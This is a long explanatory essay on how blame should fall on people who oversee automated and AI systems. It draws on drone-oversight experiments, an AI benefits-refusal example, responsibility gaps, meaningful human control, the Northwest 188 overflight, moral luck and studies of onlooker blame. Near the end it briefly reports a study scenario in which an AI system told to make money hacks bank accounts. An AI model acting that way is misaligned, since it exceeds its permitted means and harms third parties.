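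Cutting six actions to two also did surprisingly little for accuracy. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) gives more detail on the same experiment. Its statistical model implies that on the first flight, people with two actions were right about 48 percent of the time, no better than guessing, while people with six were right about 33 percent of the time, twice the rate expected from guessing. By the ninth flight, both groups were right just over 60 percent of the time. The researchers had left available the wrong actions that people in an earlier study chose most often, so the AI system mainly ruled out mistakes that few people would have made.

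### Feeling responsible for a crash nobody could prevent

Nobody in any group could have prevented the tenth crash, so nobody deserved blame for it. Even so, people with several buttons felt more responsible for it than people with one. Some participants may have chosen carelessly, and we could blame them for the carelessness, as we blame the man on the beach who didn't try to save the drowning child.

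Participants' sense of moral responsibility apparently depended on whether their choice looked meaningful. Faas and colleagues write that participants felt responsible only when they had a meaningful choice, but nobody had one on the flight they were rating. The buttons did matter on nine other flights, which may have helped make the choice look meaningful. Faas and colleagues worry that designers will be tempted to give overseers fake choices, and their own results suggest that a company could make its staff feel responsible by adding a few buttons that do nothing useful.

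People can also feel less responsible than they are. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter from the American defence studies centre DKI APCSS, warns military leaders against treating machine outputs as "moral insulation". An officer who approves a recommended strike may feel that the computer chose the target, but if he could see it was a school and could have refused, he deserves a great deal of blame.

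The drone's overseers could also refuse, but they did so in fewer than 2 percent of their decisions, probably because refusing wouldn't have saved a drone in trouble. In many other jobs, refusing is the safe choice. A person with a single "approve" button may therefore have very little control over a falling drone but almost complete control over a missile that hasn't been launched.

The participants were also judging themselves. Other researchers have used an imaginary hospital triage system to study the separate question of how onlookers judge an overseer. Neither kind of judgment settles how much blame the overseer deserves.

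### What effective oversight requires

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set four conditions for overseeing an AI system effectively:

- Causal power: the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives them only a "pseudo-option", and so does an office that ignores their objections.
- Epistemic access: they know enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what the risks are and what would reduce them.
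- Self-control: they can decide on any available course of action and carry it out. Someone whose job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander lacks this.
- Fitting intentions: they want to reduce the risks.

Sterz and colleagues hold that a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible. On their account, effective oversight also requires the fourth condition, fitting intentions, but this condition makes no difference to whether we can blame someone. In one of their examples, a racist overseeing a university admissions system overrules it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. His bad intentions make his oversight ineffective, but he is fully responsible for what he does.

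The first three conditions are too lenient as a test for blame because they only describe what a person can do and know now. An overseer who never opened the error reports lacks epistemic access, but her ignorance is culpable. Sterz and colleagues mention severe lack of sleep as a reason someone might lack self-control, but whether it excuses an overseer depends on its cause, such as a party or a double shift.

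Suppose an officer reviews an AI system's recommendations on disability benefit claims. She sees the claimant's file and the word "refuse", and she can overrule the system, but she can't see its reasons. She has causal power if her decision stands. It is harder to say whether she has epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues don't require perfect knowledge, and an overseer can sometimes manage without knowing the system's reasons. A factory worker who sees a robot arm swinging towards a colleague doesn't need to know why it is swinging. But the officer can't directly see whether a claim is valid.

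Sterz and colleagues examined the human oversight article in the version of the EU's AI Act that the European Parliament approved in 2024. The article covers correctly interpreting a system's output but doesn't mention its input, which they think can be just as important. The officer understands the output, which is one word, but she doesn't know which parts of the file the system used.

### Accepting a wrong output

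If the officer accepts a refusal and it turns out to be wrong, it is tempting to say that she should have used her own judgment. Whether she should have depends on how good her judgment is. Suppose that half of all claims are valid, the system is right about 95 percent of claims, she would be right about 80 percent on her own, and their mistakes are independent. In 100 claims, they disagree in two ways:

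System right, officer wrong: 100 × 0.95 × 0.20 = 19

System wrong, officer right: 100 × 0.05 × 0.80 = 4

When the supervisor and the system disagree, the system is right 19 times out of 23, or 83 percent. If she always defers to it, 5 claims in 100 are decided wrongly, compared with 20 if she always follows her own judgment. It would be unfair to blame her for deferring just because this claim turned out to be one of the 4 disagreements in which the system was wrong. Most of the harm from hiding the system's reasoning occurs in these disagreements, because she can't tell which 4 it has got wrong. If she could see that the system had confused the claimant's medical records with his father's, she would know at once that it was wrong.

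Despite these sums, she can still be to blame for deferring to the system in some cases. Her 80 percent is an average, and on some claims she should be nearly certain. If the file contains a surgeon's letter saying the claimant has lost both legs, and the system has refused him on medical grounds, she should overrule it. She should also overrule every refusal she disagrees with if wrongly refusing a disabled person is more than 4.75 times (19 ÷ 4) as bad as wrongly paying someone. And if she was able to phone the claimant's doctor and had time to, but didn't bother, she was careless.

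These calculations don't excuse an officer who never opens the files. Always deferring to the system may work better than always following her own judgment, but the agency doesn't need an officer for that. It employs her to catch some of the four errors, which she can't do without reading the files.

An overseer's employer affects how many of the system's errors she catches. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who see a system's answer first tend to notice the evidence that agrees with it, so it may help to show overseers the answer only after they have made up their own minds. They also suggest that overseers who have to file a report whenever they overrule the system may stop overruling it. If her employer requires a page of justification only when she disagrees with the system, it bears some of the blame for her agreeing too often.

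### Failing to spot a pattern

Suppose the system wrongly refuses 5 percent of valid claims in general, but 15 percent of those from seasonal workers, because it treats a winter without wages as a sign of fraud. The officer handles 20 valid claims from seasonal workers a month. Even if she later learns the truth about every one of them, she will see only three wrong refusals in an average month. At the ordinary error rate of 5 percent, the chance of seeing three or more is one minus the chances of seeing none, one or two:

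1 − 0.358 − 0.377 − 0.189 = 0.076

So about one month in thirteen would look this bad by chance, and we can't blame her for drawing no conclusion. An agency with 50 such officers handles 1,000 of these claims a month. It would expect 50 wrong refusals but find 150, far too many to be chance.

After six months the officer would have seen about 18 wrong refusals where she should have seen six. That is strong evidence, but only if she had kept a tally and thought to count seasonal workers separately. She could have counted hundreds of other groups, such as people with two surnames or a rural postcode. If the system had shown its grounds, she might have noticed the problem on the first claim from the words "no winter wages". She deserves blame only if the agency gave her the time and figures to look for the pattern and she missed it, or if she noticed it and said nothing.

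### Taking the job

If the officer could do little about any single claim, perhaps her mistake was accepting the post. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a duty for operators to check, before they start, whether a system will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who doesn't check, and then can't avoid a collision because of how the aircraft's systems work, may be to blame for not checking. But pilots have to rely on engineers and inspectors for much of this, so designers have a matching duty not to make the check too difficult.

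A new officer could reasonably ask how many claims she must review in an hour, what happens when she overrules the system, and whether she will learn which decisions were wrong. If the agency lies to her, or nobody there knows, she has done what she could. If it tells her she will have 20 seconds for each claim, she knows she can't do the job properly.

Taking the job anyway is wrong mainly because it misleads claimants and courts, who will believe that a person has considered each case. But someone who needs the wages and expects the agency to hire another person if she refuses deserves little blame, especially if she complains about the 20-second limit. The managers who set the limit have a much weaker excuse.

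Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that many approaches to AI safety shift the job of noticing and controlling risks onto operators and users. They call the result "laundering responsibility". An agency does something like this if it responds to every fault in its system by telling its officers to be more careful.

An organization might also ask its officers to sign for each decision. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* considers whether people could take responsibility for harm caused by AI simply through a speech act, such as declaring that they take it. An officer who signs may well owe the claimant an apology and help with an appeal. But she learns nothing about the system's grounds by signing, so signing can't make her deserve blame for missing what she had no way of knowing.

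### The responsibility gap

If the officer isn't to blame for a wrong refusal, it may seem that nobody is. Andreas Matthias raised this problem in 2004. When an ordinary machine goes wrong, we hold its designers or owners responsible because they control how it works. A machine that learns from experience may do things that none of them chose or could predict. According to *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Matthias argued that we must either accept that nobody is responsible for some of what such machines do or stop using them.

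*Instrumental Robots* (Köhler, 2020) explains that responsibility gaps are thought to arise because the machine can't be blamed, and its independence is supposed to take away people's control over what it does or their ability to foresee it. According to *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, some writers attribute the problem to opacity, whether or not the system learns. That explanation fits the benefits officer better, since she would have the same difficulty if the system had stopped learning years ago.

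Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, replies with the example of an engineer who builds a highly autonomous vehicle. Once she sends it out, she can't control it or predict precisely what it will do. She makes no effort to find or reduce the risks, and the vehicle injures bystanders. She is plainly to blame because she was negligent. If she had known that the risk was high and sent it out anyway, she would have been reckless, which is worse. Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer made the same point about negligence earlier, and Königs lists them among those who deny that responsibility gaps arise at all. He doesn't go that far, but he challenges those who believe in gaps to say exactly when gaps occur, given that they don't occur when somebody was careless or malicious.

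This reply works only if negligence deserves blame. Alexander and Ferzan excuse the parents who forgot their child in the bath, and they would also excuse an engineer who never thought of the danger. But their reason has nothing to do with AI, since they would also excuse someone who forgot to check a lorry's brakes.

Another reply appeals to the control a commander has through giving orders. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) describes a commander who orders an autonomous drone to patrol an area and attack legitimate targets. The drone bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The commander didn't control that particular strike. But Himmelreich says a person controls an outcome if they could give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if they gave it and wouldn't if they didn't. The commander controlled the risk of a wrongful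 strike in this sense, because there would have been no such risk if the drone had stayed on the ground. Himmelreich thinks this is enough control to help make the commander responsible. He leaves aside what the commander knew, so this control alone isn't enough for blame.

The benefits officer fails this test, because if she had turned the job down, the agency would have hired someone else and the risk would have been the same. The director who decided to use the system passes it. We shouldn't rely on the test too heavily, because it also clears anyone who does something terrible that a colleague would otherwise have done. But it rightly picks out the person who could have kept the system switched off. Köhler's own solution, that people are responsible for AI systems as they are for animals they use as instruments, also places responsibility with the agency, since the agency uses the system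 and the officer only checks it.

These replies cover most realistic cases, since somebody has usually skipped a test or ignored a warning. They don't cover cases in which everyone took reasonable care and the system still did harm. In those cases, nobody deserves blame, as with many accidents that don't involve AI, and blaming the overseer would be scapegoating.

The claimant may still have a grievance, because he is entitled to an explanation even if he has no one to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that a lack of anyone to blame is only one of several responsibility gaps. Another arises when nobody can explain a decision to the people it affects. The officer may have done everything right and still be unable to tell the claimant why he lost his benefit.

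### Meaningful human control

According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapons. The term still has no agreed definition. The best-known philosophical account is by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who adapt the theory of control as reasons-responsiveness and set two requirements.

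The first is tracking, which requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did very well, but only because most of the wolves were standing in snow, and it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. This is a problem for an overseer who sees only outputs. The benefits officer deferred to her system because it was right 95 percent of the time, but it may stay that accurate only while new claims resemble earlier ones.

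Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's second requirement is tracing, which means that what the system does can be traced to at least one person who designs or uses it. This is different from tracing a person's blame to their own earlier choice. The designer or user must be able to understand what the system can do and that others may fairly hold them to account for its effects. This has to be true while the system is running, whether or not anything goes wrong.

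The same person must both understand the system and accept responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume the commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Because nobody meets both requirements, the weapon is outside meaningful human control. The benefits agency may have the same problem. Its engineers know the rule about winter wages but never expect to face a claimant. The officer does expect to, but has never heard of the rule.

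The agency could fix this by making a chief engineer answerable for the system's decisions. That would satisfy the second requirement even if the officer still understood nothing about the system. So even if an agency truthfully says that its system is under meaningful human control, that is no reason to blame the officer, because someone else could have all of the control.

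## Northwest 188: inattention that harmed nobody

People died in all the real accidents discussed so far, which makes it hard to separate blame for what the operators did from blame for the deaths. In October 2009 the two pilots of Northwest 188 got so absorbed in their laptops that they flew past their destination, but they turned round and landed safely. Some people would say the pilots were lucky and deserve as much blame as if they had crashed, while others would say they deserve little.

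### Seventy-seven minutes

Northwest flight 188 was carrying 144 passengers from San Diego to Minneapolis at 37,000 feet. At 6.57 p.m., according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, the first officer acknowledged an instruction to change radio frequency. He read the new frequency back correctly and probably began to dial it in, but never completed the change. The captain had probably gone to the lavatory, so no second pilot was there to notice.

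When the captain came back, the pilots started discussing a new computer system for choosing their monthly schedules, which they both found confusing. The captain took out his laptop to show his results, and the first officer took out his own to teach him how the system worked. Airline policy banned laptops in the cockpit. The captain later said he thought they had talked for about 15 minutes.

During the silence, the airline sent the aircraft at least eight text messages, which set off a flashing green alert on a screen both pilots could see. As they neared Minneapolis, other displays showed at least nine messages about their position. None of these alerts made a sound. At about 8.01 the aircraft passed the last point on its programmed route and held its heading. The pilots realised where they were about 11 minutes later, when a flight attendant called to ask when they would land. By then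 they had overshot the airport by more than 100 miles, according to MPR News' *NTSB seeks better communications after overflown flight* (2010).

The NTSB put the time without radio contact at 77 minutes. Air traffic controllers were slow to react too. Two of them handed over to colleagues without mentioning the silent aircraft, and nearly half an hour passed before anyone realised it was out of contact. Officials were discussing whether to send fighter jets when the pilots got back in touch.

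The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the crew's failure to monitor the radio, the instruments and the progress of the flight after conversation and other activities distracted them. Within a week, the FAA revoked both pilots' licences in a letter accusing them of "a total dereliction and disregard for your duties" (MPR News, *FAA revokes licenses of wayward Northwest pilots*, 2009). Many other airline pilots wrote online that the incident was no big deal (MPR News, *FAA smackdown*, 2009).

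The pilots appealed but settled in March 2010. They accepted the revocation and could reapply after 10 months instead of 12 (Ahlers, *Pilots who overflew airport drop attempt to keep licenses*, 2010). They had to retake all their tests, according to AVweb's *Northwest's Wandering Crew May Fly Again*. They admitted no wrongdoing and said they were settling "in the interest of avoiding further publicity" (Associated Press, *Pilots who overshot airport reach deal with FAA*, 2010).

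The FAA punished the pilots although they had harmed nobody, but their punishment still depended partly on luck. If the flight attendant had called half an hour earlier, they could have started their descent on time. Controllers told investigators that they lost contact with aircraft several times a shift, usually briefly. So the pilots might well have faced a few questions and kept their licences, even though they would still have chosen to open their laptops.

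### Resultant moral luck

Most of us would blame the pilots much more if they had hit another aircraft. If we would be right to do so, this is a case of resultant moral luck, in which people who behaved alike deserve different amounts of blame only because of how things turned out. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made the problem famous in the 1970s.

Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel agent-regret, the distinctive regret a person feels at having caused harm, but he has nothing to blame himself for. In *Moral Luck*, Nagel (1979) changes the example so that the driver hasn't had his brakes checked recently. If he then kills a child because he can't stop in time, he will blame himself for the death. If no child runs out, he has only minor negligence to blame himself for. He was equally negligent in both cases, and he had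 no control over whether a child ran out.

This conflicts with a principle most people find obvious, that we can judge people only for what is under their control. Nagel thought we can't give up either the principle or the judgments that conflict with it, and that in a sense the problem has no solution. Williams later accepted that morality, in the narrow sense, leaves no room for luck. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004), he denied that morality in this sense is the most important way to judge a life.

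Nagel also suggested that when we judge negligence, we seem to multiply how much a person was at fault by how serious the outcome was. This can't be quite right, because the Northwest pilots harmed nobody, and multiplying by zero would leave them with no blame at all. Nagel himself thinks the lucky driver should blame himself a little.

### Do outcomes change what people deserve?

Enoch and Marmor argue in *The Case Against Moral Luck* that luck in how an action turns out doesn't change how much blame a person deserves. They compare two drunk drivers, Arnold and Brian, who each run a red light. Arnold gets home safely, and Brian kills a pedestrian. The outcome in Brian's case is clearly worse, but an earthquake that kills thousands is also worse than one that kills a few, and nobody is to blame for the difference. Enoch and Marmor accept that Brian should feel worse than Arnold, and that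 there may be good reasons to punish him more, such as deterrence, but they deny that he deserves more blame.

Michael Zimmerman says outcomes change what people are to blame for, but not how much they are to blame. Brian is responsible for a death and Arnold isn't, but Hartman explains in *Against Luck-Free Moral Responsibility* that Zimmerman thinks being responsible for more things doesn't make a person more blameworthy.

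Michael Moore thinks that outcomes affect how much blame people deserve. We resent people more when they cause harm, and we feel guiltier when we cause it ourselves. Moore argues that the best explanation is that people who cause harm really are more blameworthy. But there are other explanations, including outcome bias, the tendency to judge the same decision more harshly because it turned out badly.

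An example from Nagel seems to support Moore. You have left a baby in the bath with the water running, and you are racing upstairs. You already know that if the baby has drowned, you have done something awful, and that if it hasn't, you have merely been careless. Since you know this before you learn the outcome, the judgment can't just be a product of shock. But Zimmerman can accept all of this. If the baby has drowned, you are to blame for a death, which is awful, but it doesn't follow that you were more at fault when you left the room.

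The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a further argument against Moore's view, from Matt Talbert. Suppose two assassins shoot and kill the same victim. Either shot might have been enough to kill him, or it might have taken both. Theories of causation disagree about which case has each assassin contributing more to the death. If outcomes affected how much blame people deserve, we would apparently have to settle this dispute before we could judge the assassins, which seems absurd. It seems just as odd for an inattentive supervisor's blame to depend on the right theory of how she and a faulty machine together caused a crash.

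In *Accepting Moral Luck*, Hartman agrees with Moore that the driver who kills is more blameworthy. But he admits that an argument for this can't rely only on our feeling that she is, because many people also feel strongly that luck shouldn't count. He also rejects the objection that blaming her more would be unfair, because it assumes that outcomes are irrelevant, which is what the two sides disagree about.

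### Outcomes as evidence

A more modest defence of blaming people by outcome is that a crash is evidence of how careless someone was. Suppose that one driver in ten looks away from the road 10 percent of the time and the other nine look away 1 percent of the time. If crashes are proportional to time spent looking away, then for every 100 drivers the shares of the crashes are:

Careless drivers: 10 × 10 = 100

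Careful drivers: 90 × 1 = 90

If we know only that a driver has crashed, the chance that she is careless rises from 10 percent to 53 percent (100 ÷ 190). That is a good reason to investigate her but a weak one to condemn her, since the odds are still close to even.

The philosopher Lewis makes a similar objection about attempted murder in *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance*. Success is some evidence of how hard someone tried to kill, because people who try harder are more likely to succeed, but it is unreliable and courts usually have better evidence. If older criminals tried harder on average than younger ones, we still wouldn't think it fair to punish people according to their age.

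When a camera has recorded a driver's eyes, we learn almost nothing more from her crash about how often she looked away. The Uber operator in Tempe spent about a third of her trip looking down, and we would know this from the video even if the street had been empty. If recordings show two drivers glancing away equally often on the same sort of road, and we still put more blame on the one who crashed, we can't justify the difference by treating her crash as evidence that she was less attentive.

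The evidence about the Northwest pilots is good but incomplete. The flight data recorder shows that neither of them transmitted anything for over 75 minutes, so their safe landing is no evidence that they were paying attention. But the cockpit voice recorder kept only the last 30 minutes, beginning during the final approach, so we rely mostly on the pilots' own accounts of what they were doing before that. Both denied having fallen asleep, and a crash would have given us no better reason to doubt them.

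### Ten thousand supervisors

Suppose that 10,000 people each supervise a partially automated car for 250 hours a year, and that each of them looks away from the road 10 percent of the time. Once in every 250,000 hours, a car meets a hazard it can't handle, and if the driver is looking away at that moment, somebody dies. In a year we should expect:

10,000 × 250 = 2,500,000 hours of driving

2,500,000 ÷ 250,000 = 10 hazards

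10 × 0.10 = 1 fatal crash

Each driver's chance of causing a death is 1 in 10,000. The number of fatal crashes also varies by luck. Under a Poisson distribution, 37 percent of years would have none, 37 percent would have one, and 26 percent would have more than one. In an average year, nine drivers happen to be looking when they meet a hazard, and brake in time. Their passengers may well praise them for their alertness, although these drivers look away as much as everyone else.

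This year one driver has killed a motorcyclist, and cameras in all the cars confirm that she was no less attentive than the other 9,999. Enoch and Marmor would say that she deserves exactly as much blame as each of them. This could mean blaming her less than we usually would or blaming the others more, depending on how bad it is to take the risk they all took. If they had looked away only 1 percent of the time, we would expect 0.1 deaths a year instead of 1, so each driver's extra inattention adds about a 1 in 11,000 chance a year of killing someone. That deserves some blame, especially if they were looking at their phones for fun, but much less than we usually direct at someone who has killed.

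On Zimmerman's view, the motorcyclist's widow can truthfully say that this driver, unlike the others, is to blame for his death. But she would be wrong to say that the driver is more blameworthy than they are.

If Moore is right, the driver deserves more blame than the others, but it is hard to say how much more. Nagel's pattern doesn't help unless we know how many times more serious a death is than a year in which nothing happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a similar complaint by Steven Sverdlik that people who accept this kind of luck must still explain exactly how results affect blame.

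Moore's view also has a problem. He accepts that blame shouldn't depend on freakish events, such as a sudden hurricane-force wind that deflects a gunman's bullet, and a death that happens to one driver in 10,000 might seem freakish too. He could reply that the crash was rare but not strange, because drivers who don't look can be expected to hit someone sooner or later. That is fair, but it applies to all 10,000 drivers, so it is a better reason to blame them all for the risk than to single her out.

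Zimmerman's view of outcomes seems the best of the three because it explains why the widow has a special complaint against this driver, without implying that the driver is worse than people who behaved the same way. But Zimmerman also excludes nearly all luck, including luck in a person's circumstances. Suppose a man drives an old car with no automation and never looks away, but would look away 10 percent of the time in a newer one. Zimmerman would think him as blameworthy as the 10,000, which is very hard to believe.

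Moore argues that if luck in our circumstances can affect blame, so can luck in our results, because "luck is luck." Hartman, who accepts both kinds of luck, thinks this argument merely restates its conclusion. We can also draw a natural line between the two kinds, because only luck in our circumstances changes what we do. The man in the old car did not look away, but the driver who crashed did exactly what the other 9,999 did. According to Hartman, the most popular view is that we deserve blame for what we do, which may depend on luck, but not for how it turns out.

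On this view, supervisors who are equally inattentive may deserve different amounts of blame because they may be taking different risks. The Northwest pilots neglected their instruments for much longer than the Tempe operator looked down at any one time. But an airliner in cruise can often fly for several minutes without any action from its pilots, while a driver on a city street may have to act within a second or two. If the pilots deserve less blame than she does, the lack of harm is not the reason. They deserve less because their inattention was less dangerous at the time.

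### Punishment as a lottery

The law often punishes people according to the outcome of their actions, and Lewis suggests a way to make sense of this. In his example, Dee and Dum each shoot at an enemy, equally determined to kill. Dee hits and gets the death penalty, while Dum misses and gets a short prison sentence. Lewis asks us to imagine that courts made everyone who tried to kill draw straws, with death for the short straws and a short sentence for the rest. The proportion of short straws would match the risk to the victim, so each criminal would face the risk he had imposed.

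The court could replace the straws with a re-enactment of the crime, in which the criminal loses if the new victim dies. That would be monstrous, but the original crime can serve as its own re-enactment, so that the criminal loses if the victim died. Courts already do this. Lewis concludes that our practice is a disguised lottery, and that it is just only if an open lottery would be. He suspects that it is unjust, but admits he can't explain why.

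If the driver who killed the motorcyclist goes to prison for five years, which is 43,800 hours, we can think of all 10,000 drivers as having faced a 1 in 10,000 chance of that sentence. On average, each of them was sentenced to:

43,800 ÷ 10,000 = 4.4 hours

Seen this way, the law treats them equally, and quite leniently. But the lottery is harder to defend for inattentive drivers than for murderers. Lewis defends it partly by arguing that criminals volunteer for it, because they know the penalty when they commit the crime, but many drivers whose attention has faded over months don't realise they are taking part.

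A lottery also can't justify blame. We can use one to decide who bears a burden, as when an army drafts soldiers by lot, because being drafted implies nothing bad about the soldier, whereas being blamed does imply something bad about a person. Lewis points out that nobody would think a criminal more wicked because he drew a short straw. So even if it is fair to send only the unlucky driver to prison, it isn't fair to treat her as the worst of the 10,000.

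### Punishing everyone who looks away

The obvious alternative is to give all 10,000 drivers the same small penalty, such as a half-day course, which in total would take about as much time as the one prison sentence. Enoch argues in *Luck Between Morality, Law, and Justice* that if there is no moral luck, there should be no legal luck either, which seems to favour this kind of penalty. A small penalty for everyone might also deter drivers better, since few expect to kill anyone.

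Until recently it would have been impossible to find all these drivers. According to Pomona College class notes on Lewis's article, a student suggested that a lottery might be legitimate if a society can't afford to punish everyone equally. Cameras in cars weaken that excuse, but they aren't yet reliable enough to eliminate it. Ford's system rated the San Antonio driver attentive while he was mostly looking at a map. If courts relied on such a system, they would punish honest drivers who look away for six seconds and miss those who have learned to glance up just in time.

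Henning Jensen argues that everyone takes some risks, and that if we blamed people for all of them as severely as we blame those who cause harm, we would set a standard of care that nobody could live with. This is a good reason not to send 10,000 people to prison, but we can still give them a warning or a course. That is a reasonable response to someone who looks away 10 percent of the time, and it doesn't require anyone to be perfect.

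Enoch and Marmor treat who should pay for the harm as a separate question from blame. We already share the cost of bad luck through insurance. If an insurer that covers all 10,000 drivers pays the motorcyclist's family $5 million, it costs each driver $500. The insurer could charge more to drivers who look away more, whether or not they ever hit anyone.

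## Experiments on how onlookers blame operators

Most people who blame an operator know about the accident only from a newspaper or a lawyer. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that after accidents with automated systems, these onlookers tend to blame the person nearest the machine, even if that person had little control over it. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

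### How Elish reached the idea

Elish posted a first version of the paper in 2016, before the crash in Tempe. The published version relies mainly on two older accidents and the press coverage of them. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no instrument that measured the water level directly, and the tank they inferred it from stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and part of the core melted. Two weeks later, a front-page Los Angeles Times headline attributed the accident mainly to human error. An Associated Press story in May opened with the operators' mistakes and mentioned only at the end that control rooms are often badly designed.

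Elish found the same pattern in a CNN report on Air France 447. The report focused on the pilots' failure to understand what was happening, and mentioned only in its second half that Airbus already knew about the icing problem. Elish thinks certification rules encourage this. An autopilot meets its standard if it hands control back to the pilot as specified. The autopilot on flight 447 did this, so by that standard only the pilots could have failed.

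Case histories like these show in detail how a news story can draw attention away from designers. They don't show how often this happens, because Elish picked accidents whose operators attracted a lot of blame. Measuring that would require comparing the coverage of every accident of a certain kind over a long period, such as twenty years. News stories also record only what reporters wrote, which may differ from what readers concluded. And they can't show that the blame was excessive, since the Tempe operator, another of Elish's examples, probably deserved much of hers.

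Elish also gives a counterexample, in which the New York Times blamed the computer in a headline after the Therac-25 overdosed patients. By then investigators had spent months on the causes and found the manufacturer at fault. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mostly in the immediate aftermath of a well-publicised accident. Air France 447 fits this, since the court that convicted the two companies seventeen years after the crash held them solely responsible.

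### A driver with little chance to act

Experiments can test whether people blame operators too readily, because the experimenter decides how much control the operator had. Niek Beckers and colleagues (2022) gave 250 people with driving licences a short story about a partially automated car. The car had driven itself without trouble for a long time when it suddenly asked the driver to take over. The driver failed to, and the car crashed. Fifty people read each of five versions. In one, the driver was paying attention. In the other four, the driver had been distracted for seconds or minutes, either by the entertainment system or by a wandering mind.

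Participants used scales from 0 to 100 to rate the driver's awareness, the driver's ability to take over, and how responsible the driver, the car and the manufacturer were for the accident. If an interval in the table includes zero, the data don't establish an effect.

| Effect | Coefficient, in points | 99% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Distraction on the driver's awareness | −30.9 | −34.9 to −25.8 |
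| Each point of awareness on ability | 0.45 | 0.35 to 0.55 |
| Distraction on the driver's responsibility | 10.19 | 0.33 to 21.50 |
| Long rather than short distraction on responsibility | 3.78 | −0.50 to 7.60 |
| Chosen or unchosen distraction on responsibility | −4.36 | −10.26 to 1.94 |
| Each point of ability on responsibility | 0.07 | −0.07 to 0.23 |

So participants understood that a distracted driver is much less aware of the road and therefore less able to take over, but this hardly affected how responsible they held the driver. On these figures, a driver who seems 50 points less able is held only 3.5 points less responsible, or 11.5 points less at the top of the interval. Participants also didn't reliably distinguish between a driver who chose to use the entertainment system and one whose mind wandered, though that difference mattered a great deal to what the Tempe operator deserved.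 They rated the car about 65 points less responsible than the driver, and the manufacturer about 56 points less. These gaps didn't depend reliably on whether the driver had been distracted.

The wording of the question weakens the result. Beckers and colleagues asked how "responsible" each party was, and deliberately left the word broad enough to cover legal, causal, moral and role responsibility. A participant who gave the driver 90 may have meant only that watching the road was the driver's job, which was true whether or not the driver was able to do it. The written comments suggest that many participants thought this way, since they said the driver had agreed to supervise the car or should have known what the manual required. Most participants also had little experience to go on, as 201 of the 250 rarely or never drove a car with partial automation, and the researchers had not told them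 how hard it is to supervise one.

### When the person and the machine make the same mistake

Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked more precisely how blameworthy each party was and how much it had contributed to the harm. In their stories, one driver drives the car, and a second monitors the first and can override it. Each driver can be a person or a machine. The car is heading for a pedestrian, the first driver stays on course, the second fails to intervene, and the pedestrian dies.

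Participants in a study of 786 Americans blamed a human driver about 17 points more, on a 100-point scale, than a machine that had made the same mistake. They also blamed the machine less when it shared the car with a person. When the machine was the first driver, its blame rating was 57 if a human was monitoring it and 68 if the monitor was another machine that failed in the same way.

This supports Elish's idea, but the effect was smaller in later studies. The gap was about 11 points when the researchers formatted the story like a newspaper article. It was 2.6 points when they repeated that study with a representative sample of 2,000 Americans, with a 95 percent interval of about 0.9 to 4.3. The difference is probably real, but it may be too small to matter much in most cases.

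When only one driver made a mistake, people mostly blamed that driver. If the first driver was holding a safe course and the second swerved into the pedestrian, people blamed the second about 64 points more, with no reliable difference between human and machine drivers. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes a similar result with 50 people. A user told an AI system to make money, and it hacked bank accounts to do so. Participants blamed the system more than the user and rated it better able to foresee the outcome, by 68 points to 38.

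In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, Avery calls Elish's evidence anecdotal and tests the idea on Americans eligible for jury service. Thirty of them read about sixteen crashes that followed a handover from an automated car to its driver. They marked who was at fault on a scale from 0 (definitely the driver) to 100 (definitely the AI system). The average was 12.5, although in some of the crashes the driver had very little time to react. When Avery replaced the AI system on the scale with its developers or the company that created it, other groups still averaged only 12.5 and 15.4.

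A single scale can't show whether people blamed the driver a lot or just blamed the other party very little. Avery's second experiment is more informative because it compared an AI adviser with a human one. A judge set bail at $40,000, where $5,000 was arguably more usual, on the advice of either an AI system or a human expert. The defendant couldn't pay and spent a long time in jail before the charges were dropped. In both versions, the judge had the same duty to review the case. On a scale from 0 (definitely the judge) to 100 (definitely the adviser), 65 people averaged 37.6 with the AI adviser, and another 65 averaged 46.8 with the human one.

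Avery suggests that people look for someone who can be morally at fault, and blame the operator if the machine can't be. Participants did think the AI system had much less moral capacity than the human expert, and they tended to assign more fault to parties with more moral capacity.

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found a similar effect with bank employees. A two-member lending team did something wrong, and nobody could tell which member had caused it. Onlookers gave a human member 64 to 66 points of responsibility out of 100 if the other member was an AI system, but 51 to 55 if it was another person. People who imagined being the employee also took more responsibility when the other member was an AI system. By contrast, Faas and colleagues' drone overseers felt less responsible when an AI system left them only one option.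 Nyilasy and colleagues think the effect occurs because people see an AI system as less free to depart from its instructions. People's views of how much of a mind the AI system had did not explain the effect, which is slight evidence against Avery's explanation.

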